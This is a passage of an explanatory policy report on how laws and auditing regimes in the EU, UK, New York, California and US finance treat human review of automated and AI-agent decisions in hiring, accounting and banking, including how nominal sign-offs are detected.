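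The judges looked at how banks used the scores and did not treat the bank's formal responsibility for the refusal as decisive. By the same reasoning, a recruiter's name on 900 rejections would not protect the manufacturer if she almost always followed the agent. However, the ruling sets no percentage at which reliance becomes strong, and a careful recruiter would also agree with an accurate agent most of the time.

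In April 2023 the Amsterdam Court of Appeal looked more directly at the role of human reviewers. Four Uber drivers had lost access to their accounts after the company suspected fraud, and they demanded information about how it had made those decisions. Uber said its staff reviewed such cases, and a lower court had accepted this in 2021. Eurofound's *Amsterdam Court of Appeal rules Uber violated data protection rights* (2023) reports that the appeal court rejected Uber's account, finding on the facts that the reviews were only a symbolic act. The court also ruled that Uber could not use trade secrets to withhold information relevant to explaining the decisions. BDK Advokati's *Uber judgment* reports that three of the four drivers won on their requests for information, while the fourth had not sufficiently shown that Uber wrongly refused his. In October 2023 a court ruled that Uber had failed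 to comply.

On the same day, the appeal court ruled on Ola, another ride-hailing company. WageIndicator's *Ola / Drivers* (2023) lists what its drivers wanted to see, including their "fraud probability score", their earning profile and how Ola allocated journeys. In the Uber and Ola cases, the court treated several routine processes as automated decisions, including assigning rides and calculating prices. Companies make such decisions far too often to involve a person in each one, so in practice they can't use the exemption for them.

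These rulings make nominal review a poor defence in court. But the Uber drivers had to sue and then appeal before anyone tested the company's account of its reviews, and an employer with thousands of rejected applicants may reasonably expect very few of them to do the same.

### Proposed changes in the EU and new wording in the UK

The European Commission proposed rewriting Article 22 in November 2025, in a separate bill from the one that postponed the AI Act's high-risk rules. The rewrite would clarify that a company can rely on the contract exception even when a human could have made the decision. EDRi (2026), a network of digital rights groups, objects that this moves Article 22 away from a prohibition with limited exceptions. The presidency of the Council, which represents the member states, circulated its own version in February 2026 (Council of the EU, *Presidency compromise text on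 Omnibus VII*, 2026). A further advisory opinion followed in March, according to the European Parliament's *The Digital Omnibus Regulation Proposal*. If full automation becomes easier to justify, companies will have less reason to employ reviewers just to avoid Article 22.

The UK, which kept the GDPR after leaving the EU, has already made a similar change. Its *Data (Use and Access) Act 2025* replaces Article 22 and defines a decision as solely automated if it involves "no meaningful human involvement". Anyone judging whether human involvement is meaningful must consider how far the decision rests on profiling, the automated evaluation of a person's characteristics or behaviour. The responsible minister may also specify by regulation which cases count as meaningful human involvement and which do not.

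The Act sets a much weaker test for the intelligence services. Their decisions count as entirely automated only if the process gives no human an opportunity to accept, reject or influence them. A recruiter who clicks through 900 rejections has that opportunity every time, so her involvement would be enough under this test, but probably not under the one for employers.

Erskine-Fox, in *Automated decision-making in a post-DUAA world*, describes the reform, in force since 5 February 2026, as a move from "ban-with-exceptions" to "allow-with-safeguards". Restrictions remain for sensitive data, such as health records. For most other significant decisions, a company may automate fully if it informs people and lets them make representations, obtain human intervention and contest the result. The exemption is therefore less valuable, because a British employer without a genuine reviewer now faces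 extra duties instead of a possible ban.

The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO) enforces the UK's data protection law. Its draft guidance, *What does the UK GDPR say about ADM?* (March 2026), sets demanding criteria for reviewers. A reviewer should understand the system's logic and limitations, take the relevant data into account, and have the discretion and authority to change the outcome. A reviewer must also check every decision before the company applies it. Spot checks are not enough, because the unchecked decisions have no human involvement. If the manufacturer's recruiter read only 45 of the 900 rejected applications (5%), the other 855 applicants would still have received solely automated decisions. Article 14 of the AI Act could allow that sample. According to Edwin Coe's *AI and recruitment*, final guidance was expected later in 2026, followed by a statutory code of practice.

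Many employers appear to misjudge whether their hiring decisions are solely automated. The ICO spoke to more than 30 employers between March 2025 and January 2026 for *Recruitment rewired* and concluded that many were probably making solely automated decisions. Most of them had believed that their tools only supported human decisions, according to DLA Piper's *UK ICO report on automated decision making in recruitment* (2026). The employers took part voluntarily and the ICO did not audit them, so the finding gives no reliable rate for the whole market. Employers that knew their human review was a sham would also have had little reason to volunteer.

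Companies' own reports of how much they automate decisions may therefore be unreliable. In a government survey cited in the ICO's *Update to automated decision making guidance* (2026), only 1% of UK businesses handling digital personal data, and 10% of large ones, said they used automated decision-making in 2024. The ICO partly attributes the low figures to many organisations labelling their systems "decision support", and infers that those systems retain some human involvement. But its conversations with recruiters suggest that this label can be wrong.

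### New York City's Local Law 144

The City of New York's *Local Law 144 of 2021* (2021), enforced since 5 July 2023, requires employers to test some hiring software for bias. It covers tools that use machine learning, statistical modelling, data analytics or AI to produce a simplified output, such as a score or recommendation. It applies if an employer uses that output to "substantially assist or replace" discretionary decisions about hiring or promotion. The employer must obtain an independent bias audit every year, publish a summary and notify candidates before using the tool. Fines are up to $500 for a first violation and up to $1,500 for later ones, and each day of unlawful use counts as a separate violation.

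The audit compares how often a tool selects people of different sexes and races. If the tool selects 50% of men and 40% of women, the impact ratio for women is 40/50, or 0.8. American employment lawyers often treat a ratio below 0.8 as a warning sign of discrimination.

New York City's law gives employers a reason to use human reviewers only through its definition of a covered tool, which the city's rules narrowed. It does not require a human to approve anything. According to SHRM, an association of human-resources professionals, a tool substantially assists or replaces a decision, as the definition requires, when the employer relies solely on its output, gives the output more weight than any other factor, or uses it to overrule conclusions drawn from other factors, including a human decision.

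Suppose the manufacturer also hires in New York City and ranks applicants by combining the agent's score with a recruiter's rating. If the score counts for 60% and the rating for 40%, the law applies. At 50% each, the score no longer outweighs the rating, and the manufacturer can argue that the law does not apply. The rules set no minimum time for the recruiter to spend on her rating. If she enters the agent's score as her own rating, the score determines the whole ranking, but the written policy still shows equal weights. An investigator could argue that the manufacturer relies solely on the software, but would need its internal records to show it.

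Employers decide for themselves whether their tools meet the definition, with what *Auditing the Use of Language Models to Guide Hiring Decisions* (2024) calls "unfettered discretion." Few concluded that they were covered. Two months after enforcement began, Fleischer-Black's *NYC AI Audit Law* found published results from only five companies. After six months there were nineteen published audits, and the known total reached 116 by early November 2024.

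For *Null Compliance* (2024), Wright, Muenster and colleagues had 155 student investigators visit the websites of 391 employers as a job applicant would, looking for the bias audits and notices that the law requires. The students found audits from 18 employers (4.6%) and notices from 13. These counts don't show how many of the other employers broke the law. An employer without a published audit might be ignoring the law, but it might also use no such software, or use it in a way that leaves enough of the decision to humans that the law doesn't apply. Wright and colleagues call this "null compliance" because an outsider who finds nothing cannot tell whether the employer has complied.

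Nearly all the audits they found reported impact ratios above 0.8. The tools may have been fair, but employers with lower ratios also had a reason to conclude that the law did not cover them, since publishing those ratios could invite a discrimination claim. Adding a human reviewer, at least on paper, would support that conclusion.

Several people who commented on California's privacy rules said that businesses had used minimal human involvement to get around the New York law. The California Privacy Protection Agency's *FSOR Appendix B* summarises their comments but gives no evidence about particular employers. There is no measurement of how many companies did this. The audit counts do not show whether any company added a reviewer or how carefully that person worked.

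The city's own inspectors did little to resolve the uncertainty. In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller published an audit of the Department of Consumer and Worker Protection, the city agency that enforces the law. DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) reports that the Comptroller called enforcement "ineffective" and criticised the agency's complaint handling and the accuracy of its compliance reviews. The state's auditors re-examined 32 companies and found 17 possible violations, while the agency had found one, according to RiskTemplate's *NYC Local Law 144 Explained* (2026).

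The agency had particular trouble spotting violations when employers neither disclosed their use of AI nor posted an audit, according to a Comptroller's newsletter republished by the local blog 100percentbronx (2025). Those employers are the most likely to have relied on the exemption, rightly or wrongly. Many applicants did not know that software had screened them, so they had no reason to complain.

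Timko and Schmidt report in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* that the agency has committed to adopting most of the audit's recommendations. In January 2026 DLA Piper still described stricter enforcement as a future possibility. More inspections would catch employers that ignore the law, but they would do less about an employer that gives a recruiter's rating half the weight, unless inspectors also examined how the recruiter arrived at it.

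### California's definition of a human decision

The California Privacy Protection Agency faced the same problem when it wrote rules on automated decision-making technology, and it defined what a human reviewer has to do. The rules took effect on 1 January 2026, according to the agency's *CCPA Updates, Cybersecurity Audits, Risk Assessments, Automated Decisionmaking Technology*, but businesses have until 1 January 2027 to comply with the part on automated decisions. A business that uses such technology for a significant decision, such as one about a job, a loan or housing, must notify people beforehand, explain the decision on request and, with some exceptions, let them opt out.

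An earlier draft of the California Privacy Protection Agency's rules would have covered many decisions in which a person took part, because it included technology that "substantially facilitates" a human decision, for example by producing a score that a reviewer uses as a primary factor. After businesses objected, the agency changed this to technology that "substantially replaces" human decision-making, according to its *Final Statement of Reasons and Updated Informative Digest*. The narrower wording gave businesses a reason to use a human reviewer, since human review can take a decision outside the rules.

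The agency then limited who counts as a reviewer. According to the law firm Kegler Brown, a reviewer must understand what the output means and how to use it, analyse it alongside anything else that bears on the case, and be free to reach a different result. If any of these conditions is missing, the decision legally counts as made without human involvement. This rules out a senior recruiter who approves rejections without analysing them, as well as a well-informed assistant who cannot overrule the agent.

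Some businesses wanted the definition to require only that a reviewer be equipped to analyse outputs when appropriate, without having to review each one. Critics of the narrower rules warned that companies could "self-certify" out of them with a glancing human review, and asked the agency to require explicitly that reviewers have enough time and resources. The agency refused both requests. It replied that a company cannot exempt itself simply by declaring itself exempt, and that the duty to analyse the output already requires spending the necessary time on it. That interpretation helps the critics, though a minimum review time or a maximum caseload would be easier to enforce.

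Another commenter worried that the rules would cover AI agents that automate routine business functions. The agency answered that the rules apply to the extent a business uses such tools to make significant decisions about people. The rules would therefore cover the manufacturer's recruitment agent if nobody genuinely reviewed its decisions, but not the invoice agent's ordinary payments to suppliers.

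Lawyers already present human review to clients as a way to avoid these duties. An article in the National Law Review says that companies with sufficient human involvement can avoid "burdensome compliance activities", but that the reviewers will probably be relatively senior because they need the authority to change decisions. Senior reviewers are expensive, so some companies may find it cheaper to send the notices and handle the requests. Those that choose the exemption and follow the definition would have to review decisions properly. California's rule can therefore produce better oversight than a law that only requires an approval button, even though the companies' motive is to avoid regulation.

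### Whether outsiders can check the reviewer

An inspector with access to a company's systems could test each of California's conditions, but some of the evidence is much easier to fake than the rest.

| Condition | Evidence that a nominal reviewer could also supply | Evidence that would be harder to fake |
|---|---|---|
| Knows how to interpret the output | A training certificate | Her explanation of several scores chosen by the inspector |
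| Reviews and analyses the output and other relevant information | A signed approval for each case | Logs of the files she opened and for how long, and her response to planted errors |
| Has authority to change the decision | A written policy and an "override" button | Past reversals that the company accepted |

The evidence in the last column can also be misleading, since a reviewer can leave a file open while doing something else. Neither California's definition nor the AI Act's oversight rules explicitly require companies to test reviewers with planted errors.

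The California agency will seldom see this evidence unless it asks. Companies that must assess the risks of their data processing will send it the number of assessments they have carried out and some general information, including a certification under penalty of perjury. The agency dropped a requirement to submit abridged assessments, but it can demand the full reports, which companies must supply within 30 days. However, a company that believes its human reviewer takes its system outside the definition of automated decision-making has no reason to report the system as such, so the agency may not know which company to ask.

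People affected by a decision face a similar obstacle. The Uber drivers wanted an explanation that the GDPR guarantees only for automated decisions, so they first had to defeat the company's claim that humans had reviewed their cases. Uber held most of the evidence about those reviews. The ICO's draft guidance would help, because it tells organisations to keep a record of how the human was involved in each decision.

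Without such records, applicants have little evidence besides timing to judge whether a person read their application. Someone who applies at 2 a.m. and is rejected three minutes later can be fairly sure that no recruiter did. An employer can remove that clue by delaying the email until office hours.

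## Sarbanes-Oxley: sign-offs in company accounts since 2002

Under the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002, the larger American public companies pay an independent auditor to test their internal controls, including managers' sign-offs on figures in the accounts. Investors therefore have someone to check whether managers reviewed the figures, whereas a rejected job applicant can rarely find out whether a recruiter read the application. Congress passed the Act after accounting scandals at the energy company Enron and the telecoms company WorldCom. Auditors have tested controls under it since 2004, so there is a long record of how well they can tell real review from nominal review.

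### Management's assessment and the auditor's

Section 404 of the Act has two main parts, according to *Sarbanes-Oxley Act* (2025), a report by GAO, the audit office of the US Congress. Section 404(a) requires every public company's management to assess each year whether the company's internal controls over financial reporting are effective. Section 404(b) requires the company's outside auditor to test those controls and give its own opinion, called an attestation.

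Both opinions depend on whether the company has a material weakness, which is a flaw in its controls that leaves a reasonable possibility that the company will not prevent or detect a serious misstatement in its accounts in time. A company with even one material weakness cannot call its controls effective.

Smaller and younger companies need only management's assessment. Companies are exempt from 404(b) if their public float (the market value of shares held by outside investors) is below $75 million, or if their float is below $700 million and their annual revenue is below $100 million. Newly listed "emerging growth companies" with revenue below $1.235 billion are exempt for up to five years.

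The Act created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), which sets auditing standards and examines samples of each audit firm's work. It inspects firms with more than 100 listed clients every year and the rest at least every three years. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates the American stock markets, oversees the PCAOB and approves its budget.

### Testing a manager's review of a journal entry

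A journal entry records an amount in a company's books. Suppose the manufacturer owes $2.4 million at the end of December for freight and repairs that its suppliers have not yet billed. An accountant prepares an entry that adds this amount to the year's expenses and to the company's debts. If the figure is too low, the year's profit looks too high. The controller, the manager in charge of the accounts, must therefore approve the entry. She compares it with a list of open orders, asks about any difference over $100,000 and signs.

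The PCAOB's *AS 2201*, the standard for audits of internal control, requires auditors to evaluate how a company authorises and records year-end journal entries. The auditor can begin with a walkthrough, following one transaction from its origin to the accounts and questioning the staff who handle it.

The auditor then tests whether the control, as designed, would prevent or detect a material error if competent people with the necessary authority carried it out as prescribed. If an error of $1 million would be material, the controller's $100,000 threshold is precise enough. But if her list leaves out orders that engineers place by phone, she can study it for an hour and still miss them. Bromley and Powell describe this gap between means and ends, and here the auditor, an outsider, has a duty to look for it.

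The auditor next tests whether the controller does what the design prescribes. The PCAOB ranks four ways to gather this evidence, from weakest to strongest: asking the controller what she does, watching her do it, inspecting the documents she used, and re-performing the review. Asking alone is never enough. Watching has a drawback, since most people are more careful with an auditor in the room. Inspection might turn up her notes on the list of orders and an email about a missing freight bill. To re-perform the review, the auditor repeats the comparison with the same records and checks whether it leads to the same questions.

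A signature alone is weak evidence that a review control works. In 2013 the PCAOB published Staff Audit Practice Alert No. 11 after finding many deficient audits of internal control. Accounting Today's *PCAOB Warns of Deficiencies in Internal Control Audits* lists the testing of management review controls among the alert's subjects. In these reviews, a manager compares recorded figures with expected ones and investigates large differences. According to the PCAOB's *Staff Update on 2023 Inspection Activities* (2024), verifying that someone signed off a review provides "little or no evidence by itself" that the control works. The auditor has to find out what the reviewer did before signing.

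Even re-performance can't always show whether the controller read the entries. If the auditor repeats the review of 25 entries and all 25 were correct, a careful controller and one who signed without reading would both have approved them. The result is then better evidence of the accountant's work than of the controller's review. Entries that looked odd are more informative, because the auditor can see whether the controller asked about them. The standard doesn't list planted errors among its tests.

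In other respects the standard is strict about nominal review. A reasonable possibility that a control would miss a misstatement is enough for the auditor to fault it, even if the auditor hasn't found one. The auditor also needs less evidence to conclude that a control has failed than that it works. An occasional lapse doesn't necessarily make a control ineffective, but a controller who never reads the entries could leave the company with a material weakness before any misstatement occurs.

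### What inspectors found when they checked the auditors

PCAOB inspectors looked at 309 audits of internal control in 2010 and found that in 15% of them, the auditor had given an opinion on the controls without enough evidence. The 2011 figure was 22%, with some reports still unfinished, according to Accounting Today's *PCAOB Finds Problems with Audits of Internal Controls*. In about 82% of those failing audits, the auditor also lacked enough evidence for the opinion on the accounts themselves. The CFA Institute (2014), an association of investment professionals, lists tests of management review controls among the weak areas in its digest of the 2013 alert.

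More than ten years after the first of those inspections, controls with an element of review were still the most common problem PCAOB staff saw in auditors' testing of internal controls. PCAOB's *Staff Update on 2024 Inspection Activities* (2025) gives examples. Some audit teams did not evaluate the specific steps a reviewer had taken to judge whether a forecast was reasonable. Others ignored how incomplete information affected what the reviewer could detect. At smaller companies, some teams overlooked the risk that one person could prepare and post a journal entry without anyone's approval.

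These findings concern the auditors' evidence, so they don't show how many managers were signing without reading. A deficient audit may also have reached the right answer. Inspectors choose many audits because they look risky, so the failure rates are probably higher than for audits overall. Still, the auditors were trained professionals whose job was to check what reviewers had done before signing, and they knew that an inspector might check their own work. If they often failed to establish what a reviewer had done, a customer's purchasing department is unlikely to do better with a supplier's log.

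Auditors also have little commercial reason to be strict. The companies they audit pay their fees, and *Do PCAOB Inspections Improve the Quality of Internal Control Audits?* cites interviews in which auditors said that clients take little interest in the details of inspection reports. The pressure to test reviews properly comes mostly from the inspectors, and it can weaken if they become less strict.

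Some people suspect that this has begun. Inspectors found serious deficiencies in 26% of the audits they examined at the four largest firms in 2023, 20% in 2024 and 8% in 2025. These rates cover opinions on the accounts as well as on controls, so they are not comparable with the earlier 15% and 22%. The PCAOB's staff attributed the improvement in 2024 to more in-person work, better training and closer supervision. CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Are the Big Four Auditors’ PCAOB Inspection Results Too Good to Be True?* (2026) doubts that such measures explain the fall to 8%. By then the SEC had replaced most of the PCAOB's board, cut its budget and required it to reduce its staff. Unlike the year before, the PCAOB published no study explaining the improvement. The dates on the four firms' reports were also spread over nine weeks, which could mean that some firms had contested their findings.

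The post puts the odds that chance produced the drop at 1 in 14,000, but that calculation can't distinguish better audits from gentler inspections. The author acknowledges that the suspicion of gentler inspections is speculative. The law keeps draft findings confidential, so outsiders can't compare them with the published versions. If the suspicion is right, the chance of detecting nominal review can fall without any change to the statute or the auditing standard.

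### What attestation costs

Auditors don't bill separately for attestation, so GAO looked at how total audit fees changed when a company lost its exemption. Among 98 companies, the median increase in the year of the change was $219,000, or 13%. Fees had already risen by a median of $80,000 the year before, partly because some companies pay for trial tests in advance, and they rose by another $47,000 the year after. In a regression on 96 of the companies that controlled for revenue, fees were 19% higher for companies subject to attestation than for exempt ones. The sample does not represent all American public companies. An older study that GAO cites found that, between 2004 and 2007, fees rose by more than 50% in the year a company became subject to the rule, compared with about 8% at companies already subject to it.

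Critics quote higher figures. According to Ho's *House Panel Revisits Sarbanes-Oxley as Smaller Companies Cite Rising Burdens*, Representative Ann Wagner told a House hearing in June 2025 that the cost to small companies can exceed $1 million a year. One biotechnology company gave GAO a similar estimate, expecting its audit fees to double from $500,000 to $1 million and its internal costs to rise by $400,000. So Wagner's figure is believable for some companies, though it is several times the median rise in fees. Surveys of internal costs can also be misleading, because much of that money pays for management's own assessment under 404(a), which exempt companies must also do.

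Part of the cost comes from proving that a review took place. *Perspectives on Management Review Controls* (Fogarty, Beasley and Prawitt, 2020) reports interviews with accounting staff at eight public companies and, separately, with their auditors. Most of the interviewees believed that the Act had improved financial reporting. But the companies complained that auditors wanted ever more detail about each step, discussion and judgment behind a review, and that each document led to more questions and more documents. They believed that the extra paperwork had little effect on how well the reviews worked. The sample is small, and two bodies representing auditors and finance executives funded the study, but the complaint is plausible because it takes a lot of writing to show an outsider that somebody thought carefully.

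Cunningham (2025) similarly argued in testimony to Congress that the Act's compliance system "too often prioritizes process over performance." One member of a company's audit committee, the group of directors that oversees the auditors, told GAO that the hours auditors spent testing controls there had grown from 3,000 in 2012 to 8,000 in 2024, faster than the company itself. PCAOB officials answered that the standard had not changed since 2007 and that they had applied it consistently.

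Attestation may also have indirect costs. Allen (2025) told the same subcommittee that it may reduce both investment in innovation and its results at young companies. However, an earlier study by the SEC's accountants, reported by Claims Journal, advised against exempting medium-sized companies because costs had fallen and there was no evidence that a change would encourage more companies to go public.

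### What attestation catches

If attestation makes accounts more reliable, companies subject to it should correct them less often. The SEC measured how many companies in each group issued material restatements (corrections of serious errors in published accounts). GAO reproduces the SEC's averages for 2014 to 2016.

| Group of companies | Auditor attests to controls? | Material restatements per year |
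|---|---|---|
| Smaller companies below the threshold | No | 2.5% |
| Medium-sized companies above it | Yes | 2.7% |
| Large companies | Yes | 1.5% |
| Emerging growth companies | No | 4.0% |

The smaller and medium-sized groups are the fairest comparison because they sit on either side of the threshold. Their restatement rates are almost the same, which suggests that attestation may not reduce errors. However, companies can only restate errors that someone has found, and exempt companies may have more undetected errors because one fewer person is looking for them. Emerging growth companies restated more often, but they are also younger, and young companies may make more mistakes whatever their auditors do.

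In GAO's sample of 100 restatements from 2022 and 2023, 41 of the 56 companies exempt from attestation (73%) reported both ineffective controls and material weaknesses, compared with 26 of the 44 subject to it (59%). This fits the view that exempt companies have weaker controls, but the sample is limited to companies that had restated their accounts.

A 2023 study described by GAO gives more direct evidence on whether auditors had warned investors in time. Of the companies that later restated their accounts, 34% had received an adverse opinion on their controls during the period of the misstatement or the year before. The other 66% had received a favourable opinion, which the auditor revised only after the problem became public. A study of 127 frauds found that auditors had reported material weaknesses beforehand in 36 (28%).

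So auditors caught the problem in 34% of the cases that mattered most. That is below the 48% that made attentive review worthwhile in the invented example of the invoice agent, although the two percentages don't measure quite the same thing, since the auditors were judging a company's whole system of controls. The 34% also leaves out the companies that attestation helped most. A company that expects an auditor may repair a broken review beforehand, and if its accounts are then correct, it won't appear in a study of restatements.

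Investors seem to value the assurance, though it is hard to say how much. Studies in GAO's review found larger gaps between buying and selling prices for the shares of emerging growth companies, and larger discounts when they first sold shares to the public. Both suggest investors were less certain what the companies were worth. But these companies may also disclose less in other ways, so the missing attestation can explain only part of the difference.

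The interviews by Fogarty and colleagues suggest that business managers were most engaged in a review, and in documenting their judgments, when they also needed the review to run the business. A sales director who uses a forecast to plan production has a reason to question it. If the same director reviews a figure that matters only to the auditors, the main reason to be careful is that someone may test the review.

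### When an AI agent prepares the entries

The auditing standard doesn't require a person to approve every journal entry. A control can be entirely automatic, such as software that rejects an entry whose two sides don't balance. The PCAOB generally expects automated controls to be less risky than those that depend on an individual, if the company properly manages access and changes to its systems. Auditors can also use earlier tests of an automated control to reduce their work in later years. The Act has therefore long given companies a reason to replace routine human checks with software.

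An AI agent complicates this because it can treat two similar entries differently, and its behaviour may change when the supplier updates the model. In February 2026 the Committee of Sponsoring Organizations of the Treadway Commission (COSO) published guidance on generative AI. Companies use COSO's general framework more than any other to evaluate their financial controls. Deloitte's *COSO Releases Publication on Internal Controls Related to Generative AI* describes a move from testing at one point in time towards continuous monitoring, and warns against treating the guidance as a rulebook.

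Deloitte advises companies to base the amount of human involvement on the risk of each use and how far the AI's output drives decisions. Suppose the manufacturer's agent prepares 4,000 entries a month. At three minutes each, reviewing them all would take 200 hours, more than one person's working month. The company could let routine entries through automatically and have the controller approve only large, unusual or judgment-based ones, such as the $2.4 million for unbilled freight and repairs. That fits an audit whose purpose is to prevent material misstatements. But small errors can add up, so the company would also need to check the totals. If the agent understated 3,000 routine entries by $400 each, expenses would be $1.2 million too low, although no single entry would have attracted attention.

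Deloitte recommends logs that include the model and its version, the prompts, the main inputs and outputs, and the approvals. The version matters because an auditor who tests the agent in June has to consider what changed before the end of the year. If the supplier replaced the model in September, the June results may be weak evidence about the entries in December.

Deloitte also suggests monitoring override percentages, the share of outputs that people change, to detect drift in a model's performance. Combined with a second measurement, the same figure can reveal a problem with the reviewer. Say the controller changed 4% of the entries she reviewed in January and 0.5% in June. To find out why, the company could have another accountant redo a random 200 entries that she accepted in June. One error would suggest that the agent had improved, while eight errors, or 4%, would suggest that it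 was as unreliable as before and that she was now missing its mistakes.

AI can also undermine the rule that different people should prepare and approve an entry. The Center for Audit Quality's *Audit Committee Insights* (2026), a newsletter from an affiliate of the American Institute of CPAs, suggests that directors ask where automation and AI may be weakening this separation. If one agent prepares the entries and another running on the same model approves them, the log will contain two names, but both agents may make the same mistake.

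The SEC has not turned any of this into rules. In June 2026 Michal Dusza, a deputy chief accountant there, said the technology was changing too fast for prescriptive guidance, according to Ho in *SEC Staff Eye AI Reminders, Not Prescriptive Rules, for Financial Reporting*. His office was more likely to issue reminders and questions in the following months. He asked, for example, whether managers know which outside suppliers use AI in systems that affect the accounts, and whether they update their risk assessments as employees build their own AI tools.

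Without specific rules, each company has to agree with its auditor on what counts as enough evidence that a person reviewed an agent's work. Auditors will probably ask for what they expect PCAOB inspectors to accept. The companies that Fogarty and colleagues studied learned the requirements for ordinary reviews in the same way, and seldom referred to the SEC's own guidance. As long as a company needs an attestation, its auditor can therefore keep asking for approvals and detailed logs, even if no law mentions AI agents.

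### The proposal to exempt more companies

Many companies may soon no longer need an auditor's attestation of their internal controls. On 19 May 2026 the SEC proposed to limit the Section 404(b) attestation requirement to "large accelerated filers" and to raise the public float that defines them from $700 million to $2 billion, as the law firm King & Spalding explains in *SEC Proposes Reforms to Registered Offering Framework and Public Company Reporting Requirements* (2026). The SEC estimates that about 60% of the companies now subject to 404(b) would become exempt, according to the Center for Audit Quality's *ICFR’s Role in the Public Company Accountability Framework*. The proposal aims to make going public more attractive. Ho, in *SEC Proposes Expanding Sarbanes-Oxley Auditor Attestation Exemptions, Other Reforms to Boost IPOs*, links it to the SEC chairman's promise to "Make IPOs Great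 Again."

The Audit Committee Council, which advises the Center for Audit Quality, objected that attestation is an important protection for investors and that a $2 billion threshold is too broad. It also opposed a rule that would keep newly listed companies out of the large category for five years, whatever their size. It would rather reduce the burden by updating the guidance for managers and modernising PCAOB inspections. Auditors earn fees from attestation, so their side's arguments deserve some caution, but the council's members sit on the board committees that hire auditors, and their companies pay those fees.

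The public comment period ended on 20 July, according to Grant Thornton's *SEC Proposes Amendments to Simplify Filer Status*. In early August 2026 the plan was still a proposal.

The accounting firm Weaver points out in *SEC Proposes Sweeping Changes to Filer Status and Registered Offerings* that management at every public company would still have to assess the company's controls. If the manufacturer had a public float of $1 billion, it would still have to declare each year that its controls were effective, and it would still want its accounting agent to support approvals and keep logs. An auditor would still examine its accounts, and might test some of the controls behind them, but would no longer have to give an opinion on whether those controls worked. The controller would still have to sign, but anyone outside the company would be less likely to ask what she had read before signing.

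The manufacturer could still buy an attestation voluntarily, and some investors or lenders might reward it for doing so. Representatives of two credit-rating agencies told GAO that a voluntary attestation would increase their confidence in a company's financial reporting, while a third said it might make no difference to the rating.

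## Banks and brokers: what financial supervisors ask of AI agents

Even if the SEC exempts more companies from attestation, American banks and brokers will still have supervisors who examine them and can demand their records. Few buyers of AI agents are supervised as closely, so a general rule that a person must approve each action would probably appear in finance first. Neither American nor British supervisors have issued one, and human approval is mostly one control among several that a firm may choose. Supervisors hold the firm responsible for what its agents do, and in Britain they can also hold a named manager responsible. American brokers must also keep their business communications, and the SEC has imposed more than $2 billion in penalties on firms that failed to.

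### Checking the model instead of each decision

From 2011 until April 2026, guidance on model risk management was the main American text on how banks should oversee software that informs their decisions. A model, in this sense, is a quantitative method that turns data into an estimate, such as the probability that a borrower will default. Model risk is the potential for losses from decisions based on such estimates, either because the model is wrong or because staff use a sound model for something it was not built to do.

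Suppose a bank's model predicts that 2% of 10,000 new borrowers will default, and 3.5% do. A loan officer approving applications one at a time would be unlikely to notice the problem, because each file looked ordinary, but an analyst could see it by comparing the 200 predicted defaults with the 350 actual ones. Supervisors call this comparison outcomes analysis. It is part of validation, in which a bank also examines the model's design and monitors its performance as conditions change.

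Banking supervisors also expect "effective challenge", meaning criticism from experts who know enough to find faults, are independent enough to be objective, and have enough standing to get the faults fixed. California's definition of a human reviewer sets similar conditions, but for someone who reviews individual decisions. In model risk management, the experts review the model, which may make thousands of estimates without anyone approving them. Banks were therefore used to overseeing software without approving each result long before they had agents.

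### The April 2026 revision

On 17 April 2026 the Federal Reserve, the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, replaced the 2011 guidance. The new text, the Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (SR 26-2, 2026), is meant mainly for banks with more than $30 billion in assets.

The agencies kept the basic ideas but removed many specific instructions. According to the law firm Sullivan & Cromwell's memo *Federal Banking Agencies Issue Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), the 2011 text told banks to review each model at least once a year and their boards to approve the policies every year. It also suggested linking validators' pay to the quality of their work. The revision sets no timetable for validation, leaves most organisational decisions to the bank, and states that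 non-compliance "will not result in supervisory criticism".

The guidance excludes generative and agentic AI because the agencies consider them "novel and rapidly evolving". It can therefore cover only part of a single process. If a loan agent reads an application, consults a statistical credit model and drafts an offer, the guidance covers the credit model but not the agent that decides when to use the model and what to do with its output.

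Despite the exclusion, banks still need controls on the agents they run. In a footnote, the Federal Reserve and the other agencies tell banks to use their own risk management and governance practices to determine the controls for tools the guidance doesn't cover. In another footnote, they note that they may still take supervisory action if poor management of model risk leads to violations of law or to unsafe or unsound practices. Sullivan & Cromwell concludes that the general expectations for risk management still apply to banks' use of agents.

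That reading is well founded, but it doesn't help a bank's purchasing department much. Because the duty to manage risk is general, the bank has to decide for itself whether to require approval for every payment, for payments above $50,000, or for none, and then defend that decision to an examiner.

In the OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026), the bulletin that accompanied the revision, the agencies promised to issue "in the near future" a request for information covering banks' use of generative and agentic AI. Such a request invites comments and often precedes new guidance. The agencies had apparently not issued it by early December, more than seven months later.

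Some officials want stricter supervision. State attorneys general have asked Congress to move in the opposite direction from the federal agencies, according to *AGs warn Congress that AI threatens the financial system* (Pape, 2026). In October the senior Democrat on the Senate Banking Committee called on regulators to scrap recent policies that make it harder for examiners to criticise banks, out of concern that they could obstruct the oversight needed to keep up with AI risks, according to Law360's *Feds Urged To Nix Bank Examiner Limits Over AI Cyber Risks*.

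### What bank examiners may ask

By June 2026, examiners were raising AI in routine bank examinations, according to PYMNTS's *Bank Regulators Probe Industry Use of AI* (2026), which cites Reuters. *Banking Watchdogs Ramp Up AI Scrutiny as Stability Fears Mount, Sources Say* (Anand, Seers and Reggiori Wilkes, 2026) cites six people who said regulators were stepping up their efforts to contain AI risks. State agencies supervise about 79% of American banks. In September, their umbrella group published a set of questions, document requests and risk tiers that state examiners may use, as Pape (2026) reports in *State bank examiners get a playbook for inspecting AI*.

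On 4 November the OCC issued a framework for its examiners, which it announced in *Super Intelligence* (2026). The title is the Trump administration's term for AI in general. The framework covers agents and gives the clearest picture so far of how an American bank supervisor thinks about human approval.

The main principle of the OCC (2026) framework is that controls could become stricter as the potential consequences of an agent's failure or misuse increase. The software's technical sophistication matters less. The OCC gives the example of a simple rule-based agent that can initiate transactions, which may be riskier than an advanced model that only helps staff draft internal documents.

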